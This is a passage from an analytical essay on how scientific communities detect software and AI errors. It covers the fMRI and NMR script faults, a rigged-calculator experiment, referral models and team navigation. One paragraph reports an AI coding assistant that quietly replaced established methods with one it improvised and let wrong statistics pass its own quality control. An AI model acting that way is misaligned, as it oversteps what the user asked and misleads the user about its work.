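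Publication didn't fix the problem immediately either. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, from 2018, covered 270 studies that used clusters. Of these, 121 used a looser threshold than 0.001 and another 21 didn't report theirs. Studies that used FSL mostly kept to 0.01, the program's default. Each user is free to choose a threshold, but when hundreds of people accept the same default, they all make the same mistake, and one specialist can correct it for all of them by persuading the developers to change the setting.

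### The chemistry scripts

The second fault was simpler. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy measures the chemical shift of hydrogen or carbon atoms in a molecule, a number that depends on each atom's surroundings. Chemists can identify a compound by computing the shifts expected for each candidate structure and seeing which set fits the measurements. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published scripts, or short programs, that process the results of these computations.

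In the summer of 2019 Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, used the scripts to check another group's results before publication. The group was studying compounds from cyanobacteria, hoping to find some that work against cancer. According to the University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019), Luo realized that the scripts' results depended on the computer's operating system. He told his adviser, Rui Sun, and they compared results from several systems until they found the cause.

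The scripts relied on reading a series of files in the right order. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* traces the fault to a standard Python module, glob, which returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies. Willoughby said that the system had sorted the files properly when the scripts were written. ChemistryViews reports that the Hawaiʻi team tried four systems and got wrong results on Ubuntu and on one of two versions of macOS. Sun's corrected scripts sort the files themselves and warn the user of possible problems. The journal that published the original protocol issued an *Addendum* (2020) to it the following July.

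So the fault lasted about five years. Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* reports that 158 studies cited the 2014 paper. Not all of these were affected, because some never ran the scripts and others ran them on a system that sorted the files correctly. One chemist who had cited the paper told Vice that his group hadn't used the faulty script.

Luo doesn't fit exactly into either category. He was a student using published code for its intended purpose, and the first sign of the fault was a disagreement between two sets of numbers, which an ordinary user could have seen. Finding the cause and rewriting the code took more skill, and Sun supplied much of it. The discovery also needed a second run on a different kind of computer, because repeating the run on the same machine would have given even an experienced chemist the same wrong answer. The habit of repeating colleagues' calculations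 mattered more here than deep expertise, which was essential in the fMRI case.

In both cases, the specialists fixed the tool for future users but had to leave published results to the people who had produced them. Chemists rarely report which operating system they used, because it shouldn't matter, so nobody can tell from a paper whether the fault affected it. Eklund and colleagues say that researchers will mostly never know whether the fMRI findings would survive reanalysis, because the data were not archived or shared. Luo's team asked authors to check their own results with the corrected scripts. Every user still has to hear about the fault, have kept the files, and run a program again, but this is much easier than checking without help.

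### Errors that only one user will meet

Use-specific errors are harder to study outside experiments, because an error that one person made and nobody noticed leaves no record. Researchers can plant errors instead. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave university students an on-screen calculator programmed to return wrong answers to certain problems. The students thought they were helping to test a tutoring program.

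In the first study, the calculator inflated the answers to two of six problems by 15%. One problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator gave 60 instead of 52. The other asked students to divide $6,766 in tuition by 12 credit hours, and the calculator gave 648 instead of about 564. Some students saw the same calculations without the story. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they entered the correct answer despite the calculator or typed the calculation in again. Of those who used the calculator, 20 of 94 were suspicious about the first problem and 8 of 109 about the second. Only 4 of the 120 students with a faulty calculator mentioned any suspicion at the end.

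LaCour and colleagues then increased the errors, adding 120%, which made the grandmother 114. This time 53 of 87 students were suspicious of the subtraction, but only 16 of 110 were suspicious of the division. They also added two mistakes of another kind. When the calculator gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, 42 of 72 users became suspicious. When it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, though the product has to be less than 1, only 26 of 99 did.

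In these two studies the calculator was wrong in the same way for everyone, but each student worked alone and could not learn from the others, so the results show how well a person catches an error without help. In the first study, students showed suspicion on 28 of 203 occasions, or about 14%, which is close to the 10% assumed for the 20 specialists. The 14% overstates how often the students were right, because a student who retyped the sum got the same wrong answer and may have accepted it.

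LaCour and colleagues measured students' numeracy with 28 questions, and those with higher scores were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies. By their estimates, a student who scored 4.5 points higher, about one standard deviation, had roughly 2.5 times the odds of becoming suspicious in the first study and 1.7 times in the second. High scorers used the calculator just as often as the others. The third study repeated the second but offered some of the best performers a $5 gift card. Suspicion on the two main problems was no more common overall after the analysis adjusted for differences between students. The prize was small, so this is weak evidence about people with a lot at stake, but it suggests that telling users to try harder won't achieve much.

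Presenting the arithmetic as a story also helped, at least when the errors were large. A story about a grandmother gives students a reason to doubt an answer of 114 that "1,994 minus 1,942" alone does not. Scientists usually know what their numbers stand for, which should help them in the same way. But students could work out the correct answers to these problems with a pencil in about a minute, and few scientific results can be checked that easily.

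An AI system makes both kinds of error. It may tend to invent references, a shared fault that one specialist can measure and publicize. But each invented reference appears in one user's draft, so knowing the tendency doesn't tell that user which references are false. In research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, 44.5% of the references were fabricated, according to a 2026 check cited by Kubsch. Physicians who audited public chatbots judged between 5% and 13% of the answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe. Both figures come from people who were looking for errors, so they don't show how many a busy researcher or doctor would have caught.

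In a 2026 essay published by Boston University, a biostatistician who had led the statistical work on more than thirty cardiology studies described using AI to build a program that finds papers and extracts their summary statistics. The results looked good at first, but about an hour later the biostatistician noticed missing results, wrong statistics and reference numbers that belonged to other papers. All of these errors had passed the AI's own quality control. The biostatistician read the code and found that the AI had replaced established methods with one it had put together from a web search, without telling the user.

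The same author was a specialist for half of the program but an ordinary user for the other half, the software engineering, and could not properly review it. The author's colleagues and manager were computational biologists with little background in that kind of programming, and none of them could do more than sample the output. This is only one case, and nobody knows how many errors remained, but it suggests that a plan to make every user competent has to specify which skills they need, because AI lets people produce work in fields where they have no training.

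### Alone with an AI system

Kubsch explains why this should worry people who rely on the community to catch errors. When researchers evaluate one another's work at meetings, in workshops and in peer review, a later check may catch what an earlier one missed. Somebody who hands a task to an AI system divides the labour in a similar way, but without the later checks.

Kubsch considers whether the user could pass the evaluation to a second AI system, and then have a third evaluate the second's work. Each step produces another output that somebody has to accept or reject. In Kubsch's view, a user who accepts the last output without examining it has given up evaluating altogether.

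Checking everything would remove the benefit of using AI, so Kubsch wants users to look harder where they have reason to doubt. For example, a student might ask an AI system why a bouncing ball rises a little less each time. A correct answer is that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound when it hits the floor. Anyone who remembers that energy is conserved can reject the plainly wrong answer that each bounce uses up energy. The dangerous answer is that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so a little energy is lost. It uses the correct terms, and its first half is true. To see the mistake, the student has to know that gravity gives all of that energy back on the way down.

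A novice may do as well as an expert on the first two answers, but not on the third. A student who lacks the physics can at best notice that the answer doesn't connect with anything they know, and leave the question open until someone can help. Kubsch thinks that many people, including some who know enough to be suspicious, accept an answer because it is worded confidently. A person's confidence is some evidence that they are right, because people who are confidently wrong lose their reputation. But AI developers train their systems to give answers that users like, so the systems sound confident whether or not they are right.

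Kubsch argues that among people who know enough, the disposition to act on their doubts matters most. The calculator experiment gives this some support, since most students who could presumably have subtracted 1,942 from 1,994 didn't question the answer. But it also counts somewhat against this view, because numeracy predicted suspicion and a reward for good work had no clear effect. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measured disposition, especially when the AI's output is wrong but sounds confident. It is therefore uncertain how much better experts do than novices on such output, and whether the difference comes from knowledge or habit.

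### What colleagues and reviewers can still see

Scientists who use AI seldom work alone for long. They show their results to co-authors, present them to colleagues and submit them to journals. Kubsch also makes this point, citing Schwartz, a physicist who used AI to finish in two weeks a calculation that would otherwise have taken months. Schwartz checked the doubtful steps and then submitted the paper to a journal, where reviewers could look for remaining errors. A member of the public who asks AI about a diet has no such further checks.

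How much later readers help depends on who they are. Suppose each of the 1,000 users with a use-specific error shows it to three colleagues. If the three are ordinary members of the community, each adds another 0.2% chance of catching it, and the number caught rises from 2 to about 8. If all three are specialists, it rises to about 270, which is better than making every user competent and having nobody else look. But the 20 specialists would then have to read 150 papers each. If all 1,000 users could check, three colleagues chosen at random would bring the total to about 340. The argument that colleagues and reviewers will catch these errors is therefore strongest in a community that already has a lot of competence or is good at sending work to the right readers. Real reviewers may also catch fewer errors than these figures assume.

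All of this assumes that later readers can see the error, and they usually see the manuscript, not what the AI returned. Some errors are still recognizable in the manuscript. Anyone can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist. A reader who knows the subject may doubt an effect that is far too large, and a careful reader may notice that a total in a table doesn't match the rows above it. If a paper describes its method accurately, a reviewer can object that the method doesn't suit the data.

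Other errors are no longer visible by the time anyone else looks. In the calculator experiment, a reader told only that the grandmother was 60 has no reason to object, whereas one who also sees the two dates can do the subtraction. A plausible number that an AI system miscopied from another paper is the same kind of error. So is a paper that an AI search missed, unless the reviewer happens to know it. If an AI system replaces an established method with its own and the user doesn't notice, the manuscript may name the established method, and the reviewers will then approve a method that nobody used.

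Authors can make some of these errors visible again by publishing their data, their code and the AI's original output. A specialist could then rerun the analysis or compare the extracted numbers with their sources. But the record has to include whatever went wrong, and authors can't always predict what that will be. Before 2019, a chemist describing an NMR calculation in detail would have had no reason to mention the operating system.

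## How a user notices trouble and finds someone who can judge it

The 20 specialists rarely see other people's use-specific errors, so they rarely catch them. They could catch many more if users brought them doubtful results. For such a referral to work, the user has to notice that something may be wrong, the result has to reach the right person, and that person has to catch the error.

Suppose each of the 1,000 users has one error in their output and a 30% chance of noticing that something is wrong. Half of the doubtful results reach someone competent, who catches the error 30% of the time. This is higher than the 10% for routine work because a specialist who knows that somebody has doubts will look harder. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045, so the community catches 45 of its 1,000 errors. Without referrals, it caught 2, and it would catch 100 if everyone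 could check.

Referral to one specialist is therefore much better than nothing, but less than half as good as making everyone competent. Referral catches more errors if the user asks more people. Five specialists who judge independently all miss an error with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so at least one catches it 83% of the time. The community then catches 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.83, or about 12.5%, of its errors. This is more than it would catch if everyone were competent, but each of the 20 specialists has to read about 38 of these cases, plus any correct results that users doubted. The calculation assumes that a case reaches either five competent people or none.

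| Errors caught, out of 1,000 | One specialist per case | Five independent specialists per case |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 45 | 125 |
| If every doubtful case reached the right people | 90 | 250 |
| If every user noticed their error | 150 | 416 |

Asking more specialists cannot raise the total above 150, because the other 850 errors never reach a competent reader. With five specialists on each case, failure to notice errors limits the total most.

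The 30% rate for noticing may also be too high. Students in the calculator experiment showed suspicion about 14% of the time when the errors were small and about 35% when they were large. At 14%, even five specialists per case would catch only 58 errors out of 1,000. Universal competence may therefore again catch more of the subtle errors, provided that competent users still catch 10% of them.

### How much a user must know to be suspicious

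As the line-fitting example showed, a user with a rough idea of the right answer can catch large errors but not small ones. The more the user knows, the smaller the errors they can catch. Suppose an AI system goes through a set of papers and reports the average litter size of a species of mouse. Someone who knew only that litters are smaller than 50 would reject an answer of 60 but accept 30. A biologist who knows that mice usually have between four and twelve pups would reject both. If the system reports 9 and the average in the papers is 7, even the biologist would have no reason to doubt the answer and could find the error only by checking the papers.

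Interactional expertise falls between a rough idea of a field and full competence in it. The sociologists Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, define it as the ability to discuss a field's work with the people who do it, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do that work. Collins, the standard example, spent years studying the scientists who search for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he can discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he cannot do their experiments or work through the mathematics.

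A person like that lacks fallback competence but would be very useful in a referral. Collins could presumably tell that a claim would strike physicists as odd, work out which of them to ask, and follow the reply. Requiring this of every user would be too much, because he acquired the ability through long contact with one field, and AI tools take their users into many fields. Most users only need to be able to tell a specialist what they did, what they expected and what they got.

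A more serious weakness of judging by plausibility is that it misses errors that agree with what people expect. Uygun Tunç (2022), in *We should redefine scientific expertise*, discusses Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist who designed whole experiments and then invented the data instead of running them. His results went in the direction the field's dominant theories predicted, so they aroused no suspicion. The fraud became public in 2011 and led to the retraction of 59 papers. A tool doesn't try to deceive people as Stapel did, but an unintentional error that supports the accepted theory is accepted just as easily. A correct result that contradicts the theory is more likely to look wrong. Knowing the accepted theory better doesn't fix this and may make it worse.

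Working with AI also makes trouble harder to notice in other ways. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) points out that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, and that even experienced researchers lose track of which statements came from evidence and which from the AI. It also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and doesn't show whether the confidence or the reduced effort came first.

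### The comfort of knowing that somebody understands

The community view may make users less likely to notice trouble. If they know that specialists understand a tool, they may feel that they understand it too.

Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether people feel they understand something better when they are told that scientists understand it. They published four online experiments as *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*. Nearly 700 volunteers read brief descriptions, without explanations, of invented phenomena such as a new kind of glowing rock or a weather system with helium rain. Some descriptions added that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that they did not. The volunteers then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 69 people, the average rating was 2.42 if scientists understood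 the phenomenon and 1.79 if they didn't, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016).

The second experiment, with 106 people, added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but could not share their knowledge because it was a government secret. The average rating was 1.93 when scientists understood and could share what they knew, 1.77 when they had to keep it secret, and 1.63 when they didn't understand. Other people's knowledge seems to reassure us mainly when we could in principle get at it. The third experiment, with 244 people, tested whether volunteers felt social pressure to claim understanding, or were really rating how understandable the phenomenon was. In either case, describing the phenomenon as easy or hard should have changed the effect, but it didn't. In the fourth, with 257 people, Sloman and Rabb shortened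 the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation. The gap shrank but remained, at 2.10 against 1.90. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the effect in China as well.

All of these averages are near the bottom of the scale, so hardly anybody thought they understood helium rain. The experiments also had no group that heard nothing about what scientists knew, so they couldn't show whether hearing that scientists understood it raised people's ratings or hearing that they didn't lowered them. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* reports three further experiments, with 1,080 people, that added such a group. People in that group rated their understanding as highly as those who read that experts understood. Those who read that experts did not understand gave lower ratings.

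Learning that experts understand something therefore doesn't seem to inflate people's confidence. One explanation is that people already assume experts understand it. That would be no better for the community view, because users would feel reassured about a tool without having heard of any specialist. A possible remedy comes from Heidari and Mohseni, who want papers to state whether any human can explain an AI-found result. A statement that nobody can explain it might make readers more careful. This is an extrapolation, because the volunteers rated strange phenomena, not the output of tools they used at work.

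Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply the same line of thought to scientists. An illusion of understanding is a mistaken belief about how well one understands something. They describe three that AI tools may encourage:

- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do.
- They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
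- They may think a tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, when it has taken on those of its developers and training data.

The first illusion stops referrals most directly, because a user who feels they understand an analysis sees no need to ask anyone about it. The second would be harder for a specialist to correct, because the specialist sees the results a user sends but not the hypotheses the user never considered. Messeri and Crockett also cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI when a task seemed objective, required careful thought, or was difficult, and when they had a lot of work. Much of science fits that description, and these are also the tasks on which a user most needs a second opinion. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are vulnerable to these illusions, but they don't measure how many have them.

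Users can also be reassured when they hear of no problems. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that a person may sometimes reject a claim by reasoning, "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." This reasoning is good only if the person has what Goldberg calls coverage. Someone in their community must be able to discover such facts quickly and report them, and the reports must reach the person.

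*Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) extends this to objections against expert opinion. Hrishikesh Joshi had argued that laypeople lose their grounds for trusting experts unless they see the experts answer even poor objections. Levy replies that people who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer to it either. Laypeople may ignore an objection without seeing it answered if they have good reason to believe that experts would have addressed it if it deserved an answer, that experts would have changed their minds if it was strong enough, and that laypeople would have heard about the change.

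The last condition often fails. Suppose a video claims that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than the accepted 2.5 to 4 degrees. Levy would not dismiss the video on grounds of coverage, because no newspaper would report so small a revision. The same goes for a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, because the topic is too obscure. Most faults in scientific software are at least as obscure. A chemist who decided in 2018 that the NMR scripts must be sound, because otherwise someone would have said so, would have been wrong. And as Levy grants, people cannot tell for themselves whether they have coverage.

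The earlier figures can be used to estimate how much the lack of a warning should reassure a user. Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a shared fault in the tool. With 20 specialists, a fault that affected every use would have had an 86% chance of coming to light within 1,000 uses. If no warning has appeared by then, the chance of a fault falls to about 1.5%. With only one specialist, it falls to about 9%. With 20 specialists but only a 50% chance that a warning would reach the user, it falls to about 6%. For a fault like the one in the fMRI packages, which routine use could hardly reveal, it stays at about 10%. The lack of a warning is also no evidence about errors in the user's own output, because nobody else has seen it.

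Reasoning from silence is most harmful when a user has already noticed a possible problem. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, analyses coverage as a way of closing an argument with very little discussion, which lets people dismiss surprising claims. The user's own suspicion can be one of those claims. A user who finds an odd number in the output of a famous package may decide that thousands of people would have complained if the package were wrong, and never ask whether the mistake is in their own use of it.

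### Choosing whom to ask

A user who does want a second opinion has to find someone qualified to give it. Suppose a marine biologist asks two colleagues whether a package handled repeated measurements properly. One says yes, the other says no, and the biologist cannot follow either explanation. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice in this position can reasonably believe one expert over the other. He thinks, contrary to Hardwig, that such trust need not be blind, because people who cannot judge an expert's reasons may still have evidence about which expert has better ones. He discusses five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their competence, signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

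A novice learns little directly from experts' arguments, which rest on claims that only people in the field can assess, but can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other never manages to reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because practised debaters sound well informed whether or not they are.

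How much the agreement of other experts counts as evidence depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. More generally, if X accepts a claim and Y then accepts it too, Y's opinion is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A colleague who agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong adds no evidence, even though the two sometimes disagree.

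In the referral example, a specialist catches 30% of errors and so approves 70% of wrong results. Suppose they also approve 90% of correct ones. A user who thought a result as likely to be right as wrong should then put the chance that it is right at 56% after one approval (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56) and at 78% after five independent approvals. If the other four specialists merely repeat what the first one said, the chance stays at 56%. They also catch no further errors, so the 12.5% in the referral calculation would drop back to 4.5%.

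Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a degree shows that established members of a field found someone competent by the field's own standards. But credentials can mislead badly. Uygun Tunç notes that Stapel had awards and plenty of research funding, which scientists often take as signs of excellence, and that he would also count as an expert under Goldman's 2001 definition, which requires only extensive knowledge and the skill to apply it to new questions. Uygun Tunç would instead define experts as reliable informants, who speak competently, honestly and completely. This definition is more useful to a user with a doubtful result, because they need someone who will admit when a case is outside their competence, and a degree doesn't certify that.

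Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. By the same reasoning, a user should be a little wary when the seller of a package says it works. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder to detect, because everyone the user could consult may share it.

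Goldman suspects that track records are the best evidence, though it isn't obvious how a novice could judge an expert's past answers. He points out that many answers become easy to check later. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, people who cannot explain why an air conditioner broke can tell when it is running again. Some software repairs are also easy to check. A chemist who has never programmed can see that an NMR calculation gives the same shifts on two computers after someone has sorted the files, and can ask that person for help next time. Once a few people have proved themselves, the novice has some reason to trust those they train or recommend.

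A novice seldom knows the track records of the experts who disagree. Goldman calls his conclusion a cause for neither elation nor gloom, and others are less hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether novices can reliably get from uncertainty to a better justified judgment in such cases.

Scientists are not usually complete novices, though, and can also judge one another's authority by what Kitcher, in 1993, called calibration. In direct calibration, as Goldman explains it, scientists compare a colleague's opinions with their own on the same subject. In indirect calibration, they rely on the opinions of scientists they have already calibrated directly. The marine biologist might know enough basic statistics to see that a statistician in the next building is usually right about it, and then ask that statistician to recommend someone who works on repeated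 measurements.

This is probably how many referrals work, but each step adds a chance of error. If the biologist has a 70% chance of picking a good statistician, and a good statistician has a 70% chance of naming the right specialist, the case reaches that specialist this way about half the time. Direct calibration is also flawed, because it measures how often a colleague agrees with the person judging them. A biologist who misunderstands p-values will think highly of a colleague who misunderstands them in the same way.

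Finding someone who can judge the trouble looks easier to improve than noticing it. A field could publish a list of who has diagnosed which faults in which tools. This would give newcomers the track records that Goldman says they usually lack. Users would still take some doubtful cases to the wrong person, but they would less often choose someone just because that person works nearby.

### Holding a result back until someone has examined it

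A referral normally begins with a suspicion, but Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a system in which it can begin without one. They define verification debt as the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. An unchecked idea creates debt once a researcher builds on it, for example by designing an experiment around it, but not while the researcher is only exploring it and everyone can see that it is provisional.

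To keep track of the debt, a research group would draw a map of its project. The map shows the questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, how they depend on one another, and whether each came from a person or an AI system. It also shows who has checked what, and when. At certain points, which Celik and Al-Hashimi call decision gates, the project cannot continue until someone has examined the claims the next stage depends on. Each important item has a named reviewer. If an item lies outside the researcher's expertise, the researcher assigns it to a suitable reviewer, and the project cannot pass the gate until that person has finished.

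In one of their examples, a question leads a researcher to a first claim, which rests on an assumption the AI supplied. The researcher has checked both. The AI then proposes a second claim that builds on the first, and the researcher plans a test of it. Nobody may adopt the outcome until the test is complete. If the assumption later turns out to be false, the map shows which claims need to be checked again.

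Of the three steps, the gate replaces noticing. If every error reached the referral step whether or not the user suspected anything, the community would catch 150 errors out of 1,000 with one specialist per case and 416 with five. The real gain would be smaller, because the user still has to recognise that an item matters and that they are not competent to judge it. That is probably easier than recognising that the item is wrong. But Celik and Al-Hashimi concede that important assumptions are harder to spot outside one's own field, and a user with an illusion of understanding will not think that the item is outside their field.

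The rule also has a large exception. The gate is supposed to stay closed for items that need an outside reviewer, but the general rule lets the person in charge explicitly accept the remaining debt and go on. This is sensible up to a point, since research would stop if scientists had to verify everything. It also lets a busy researcher easily bypass the reviewer, although the map will at least show that they did.

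Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that a recorded check may have been superficial, and that a neat diagram can make a weak argument look strong. They also warn that agreement among several AI agents is not independent evidence if the agents, like the guru's followers, rely on the same sources or on each other's output. Nobody has yet tested the system. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest comparing it with ordinary AI-assisted work to see whether researchers using it find more of the serious errors, and how much time the map takes to maintain.

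The biggest problem could be the wait for an expert. An AI system may produce an analysis in minutes, and Celik and Al-Hashimi note that an expert may also be able to assess a claim in minutes, while a novice would need days. But the expert has other work. If the only suitable reviewer is away for a month, the researcher has to wait that long to use the analysis, find someone less suitable, or use it before it has been checked.

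## How a research team works on when its instrument fails

Someone writing a paper can usually wait a month for the right expert, but a navigator needs the ship's position every three minutes. Such urgent work favours an answer between the community view and the individual view, in which every working team must have fallback competence, though most of its members may lack it.

The best-known study of a team that lost its tool in the middle of a job is by Hutchins, who made the earlier comparison between algebra and the nomogram. In the early 1980s he was recording the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier when the ship lost power on its way into San Diego harbour and its gyrocompass failed. He calls the ship the Palau in his book about the team, *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

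### The sum behind each bearing

Close to shore, up to ten people shared the job of fixing the Palau's position. As in the earlier example of distributed cognition, some took bearings (the directions of landmarks), one recorded them and one plotted them. According to Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, the crew took bearings on three landmarks for each fix. Two bearings, drawn as lines on the chart, are enough to give a position, and the third provides a check. The three lines normally enclose a small triangle, which grows if one of the bearings is wrong.

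The plotter needs bearings measured from true north. The gyrocompass supplied that direction to the sights, so the crew could read true bearings straight off the scale. Once it failed, they could measure only the relative bearing, which is the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To turn this into a true bearing, someone had to add three more numbers:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

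The compass heading is the direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass. Deviation is the error that the ship's own magnetism causes in that compass, and it changes as the ship turns. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, which depends on where the ship is.

Suppose a lighthouse lies 60° to the right of the bow, the compass heading is 20°, the deviation is 3° and the variation is 14°. The true bearing is the sum of these, 97°. Someone who forgets the deviation gets 94°, and if the lighthouse is 4,000 yards away, the line on the chart will pass about 210 yards from the ship. Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix from three landmarks takes nine, while the ship keeps moving.

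### How the team came to share the work

At first the plotter and the recorder had no settled way to divide the addition between them. Each tended to start with the numbers he already had. The recorder heard the relative bearings from the crew at the sights, and the plotter got the heading from the magnetic compass. After the 12th calculation the plotter could no longer keep up with the arithmetic in his head and got a calculator. During the 16th he handed it to the recorder and told him what to add. Hutchins found that the team was neither faster nor more accurate with the calculator. Its main effect was to change who did which part of the job.

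A worse problem was that they had left out the deviation. They made 24 calculations before they realized that this was causing large errors in some of the positions. After about thirty, they settled into adding the heading, deviation and variation first and reusing the sum for all three landmarks, which cut the number of additions from nine to five. Around the 42nd calculation they began to call this sum the "total", so one of them could ask the other for it with one word.

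Nobody had planned this division of labour. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that it arose because each person adjusted to what his own part of the job seemed to need at that moment. Some of the team's response was deliberate, but the team settled into the new arrangement before any of its members understood it.

In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds this last claim hard to accept. He sees only individuals who have split up a task, and points out that one person can fix a ship's position alone if there is no hurry. *How systemic cognition enables epistemic engineering* also criticizes Hutchins for playing down individuals and how they acquire their skills.

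The second criticism matters more for fallback competence. Whether or not an organization can discover anything, the Palau's team could work out a new procedure only because its members already had the knowledge and skills it required. They could add angles, knew what a magnetic compass measures, and could recognize a bad fix. None of them needed to have practised the whole routine. Likewise, a research group may be able to work without its analysis software even if no member could replace it alone, as long as one understands the data format, another the statistics and a third the instrument.

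Working it out on the spot takes time, though. The Palau's team had time for 24 faulty calculations because each took a minute or so at most. If each attempt meant a day of analysis, the same number would take a research group nearly five weeks. The Palau is also a single case, and the team on its bridge may not have been the ship's only protection. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a contributor to a maritime forum recognizes Hutchins's description from US Navy ships of 1972 to 1987, but adds that a second team elsewhere on the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and an immediate backup.

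### Why seniors could catch juniors' mistakes

Navigation teams also make mistakes when all their equipment works. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed teams on several ships and found surprisingly high error rates. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves, so the finished chart did not show how many there had been.

According to Seifert and Hutchins, a person must be able to see or hear an error to catch it, know enough about the work to recognize it, and be paying attention. Having a different perspective on the work also helps. The crew member at the sight may treat a bearing as three digits to read off a scale, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction and so is more likely to notice that it points the wrong way.

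On the Navy's career path, novices begin by gathering data and later move on to processing it, which is also the order in which data travel through the team. The person who receives a bad bearing has therefore taken bearings and knows how they go wrong. The plotter's dependence on the crew at the sights is translucent, in the sense introduced earlier. Seifert and Hutchins don't think anyone designed the career path to give plotters this knowledge.

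Having done the junior job also helps a senior work out what caused an error. In one of their examples, a ship lay directly west of its harbour at noon, and somebody asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 4 p.m. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw that the novice had worked out how far away the ship could be and still get home in four hours, so he could correct the novice's reasoning as well as his answer. The right method is to subtract the time needed to return from the present position, then spend half of what remains going west. If the harbour is an hour away, that leaves three hours, so the ship can go on for an hour and a half.

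Overlap also lets one member stand in for another. Hutchins argued in a 1990 chapter, summarized in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, that the way knowledge is spread over the team makes it very robust when one component fails. Suppose a task has three parts, a different member of a research group knows each part, and each member is away one day in ten, independently of the others. The group can do the whole task on only 73% of days (0.9³). With a separate backup for each part, it can do so on 97% of days (0.99³).

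Such overlap takes time and attention. Seifert and Hutchins note that people busy with their own part of the job have less attention for other people's errors, and may have time only to complain about an error without explaining it. Some ships therefore appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches the others. With one fewer skilled person calculating, the team may make more errors, but it also catches more of them.

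### When a tool takes over the junior jobs

A tool that gathers the data removes the first step of the career path. The plotter's successors receive the tool's output but have never produced such data themselves, so they can look at an error without knowing enough to recognize it.

According to *Compasses*, a chapter of a standard navigation manual, magnetic flux gate compasses, a newer type, can correct for both deviation and variation automatically, so their users never have to do it themselves. A team that had used only these compasses would presumably be even more likely than the Palau's team to forget the deviation.

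The loss of the gyrocompass was at least obvious. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite receiver lost its signal and switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The officers didn't notice for more than a day, so even an officer who could navigate well by hand had no reason to start. *On Your Watch*, a study of the accident, argues that automation changes the work people do and delays their chances to detect and recover from errors.

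*Batten the Hatches* (2026) asked 16 military mariners how they would respond if a ship's systems failed. Several believed that reliance on electronic navigation had weakened traditional skills. One described new equipment meant to address the problem by photographing the night sky. It may well be a good backup, but it is another tool whose users don't practise those skills.

Junior research jobs include cleaning data, extracting numbers from papers, calibrating instruments and writing the first version of an analysis. Most of today's senior scientists once did these jobs by hand, so a group that gives them to an AI system this year will still have people who can do them for a while. It will lose that ability as those people leave, unless newcomers still do some of the work. The same thing can happen to a whole field. Even seniors who did these jobs may be worse at diagnosing an AI system's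 errors than a student's, because their own early mistakes are a poor guide to errors that few students make, such as inventing a reference that looks real.

Juniors also lose the chance to learn from mistakes, including those they watch others make and correct. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a study guide to Hutchins's book, includes the question of why some errors may be better than none. A tool that never made a mistake would do the immediate job better, but people would learn less from working with it.

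### Teams in the laboratory

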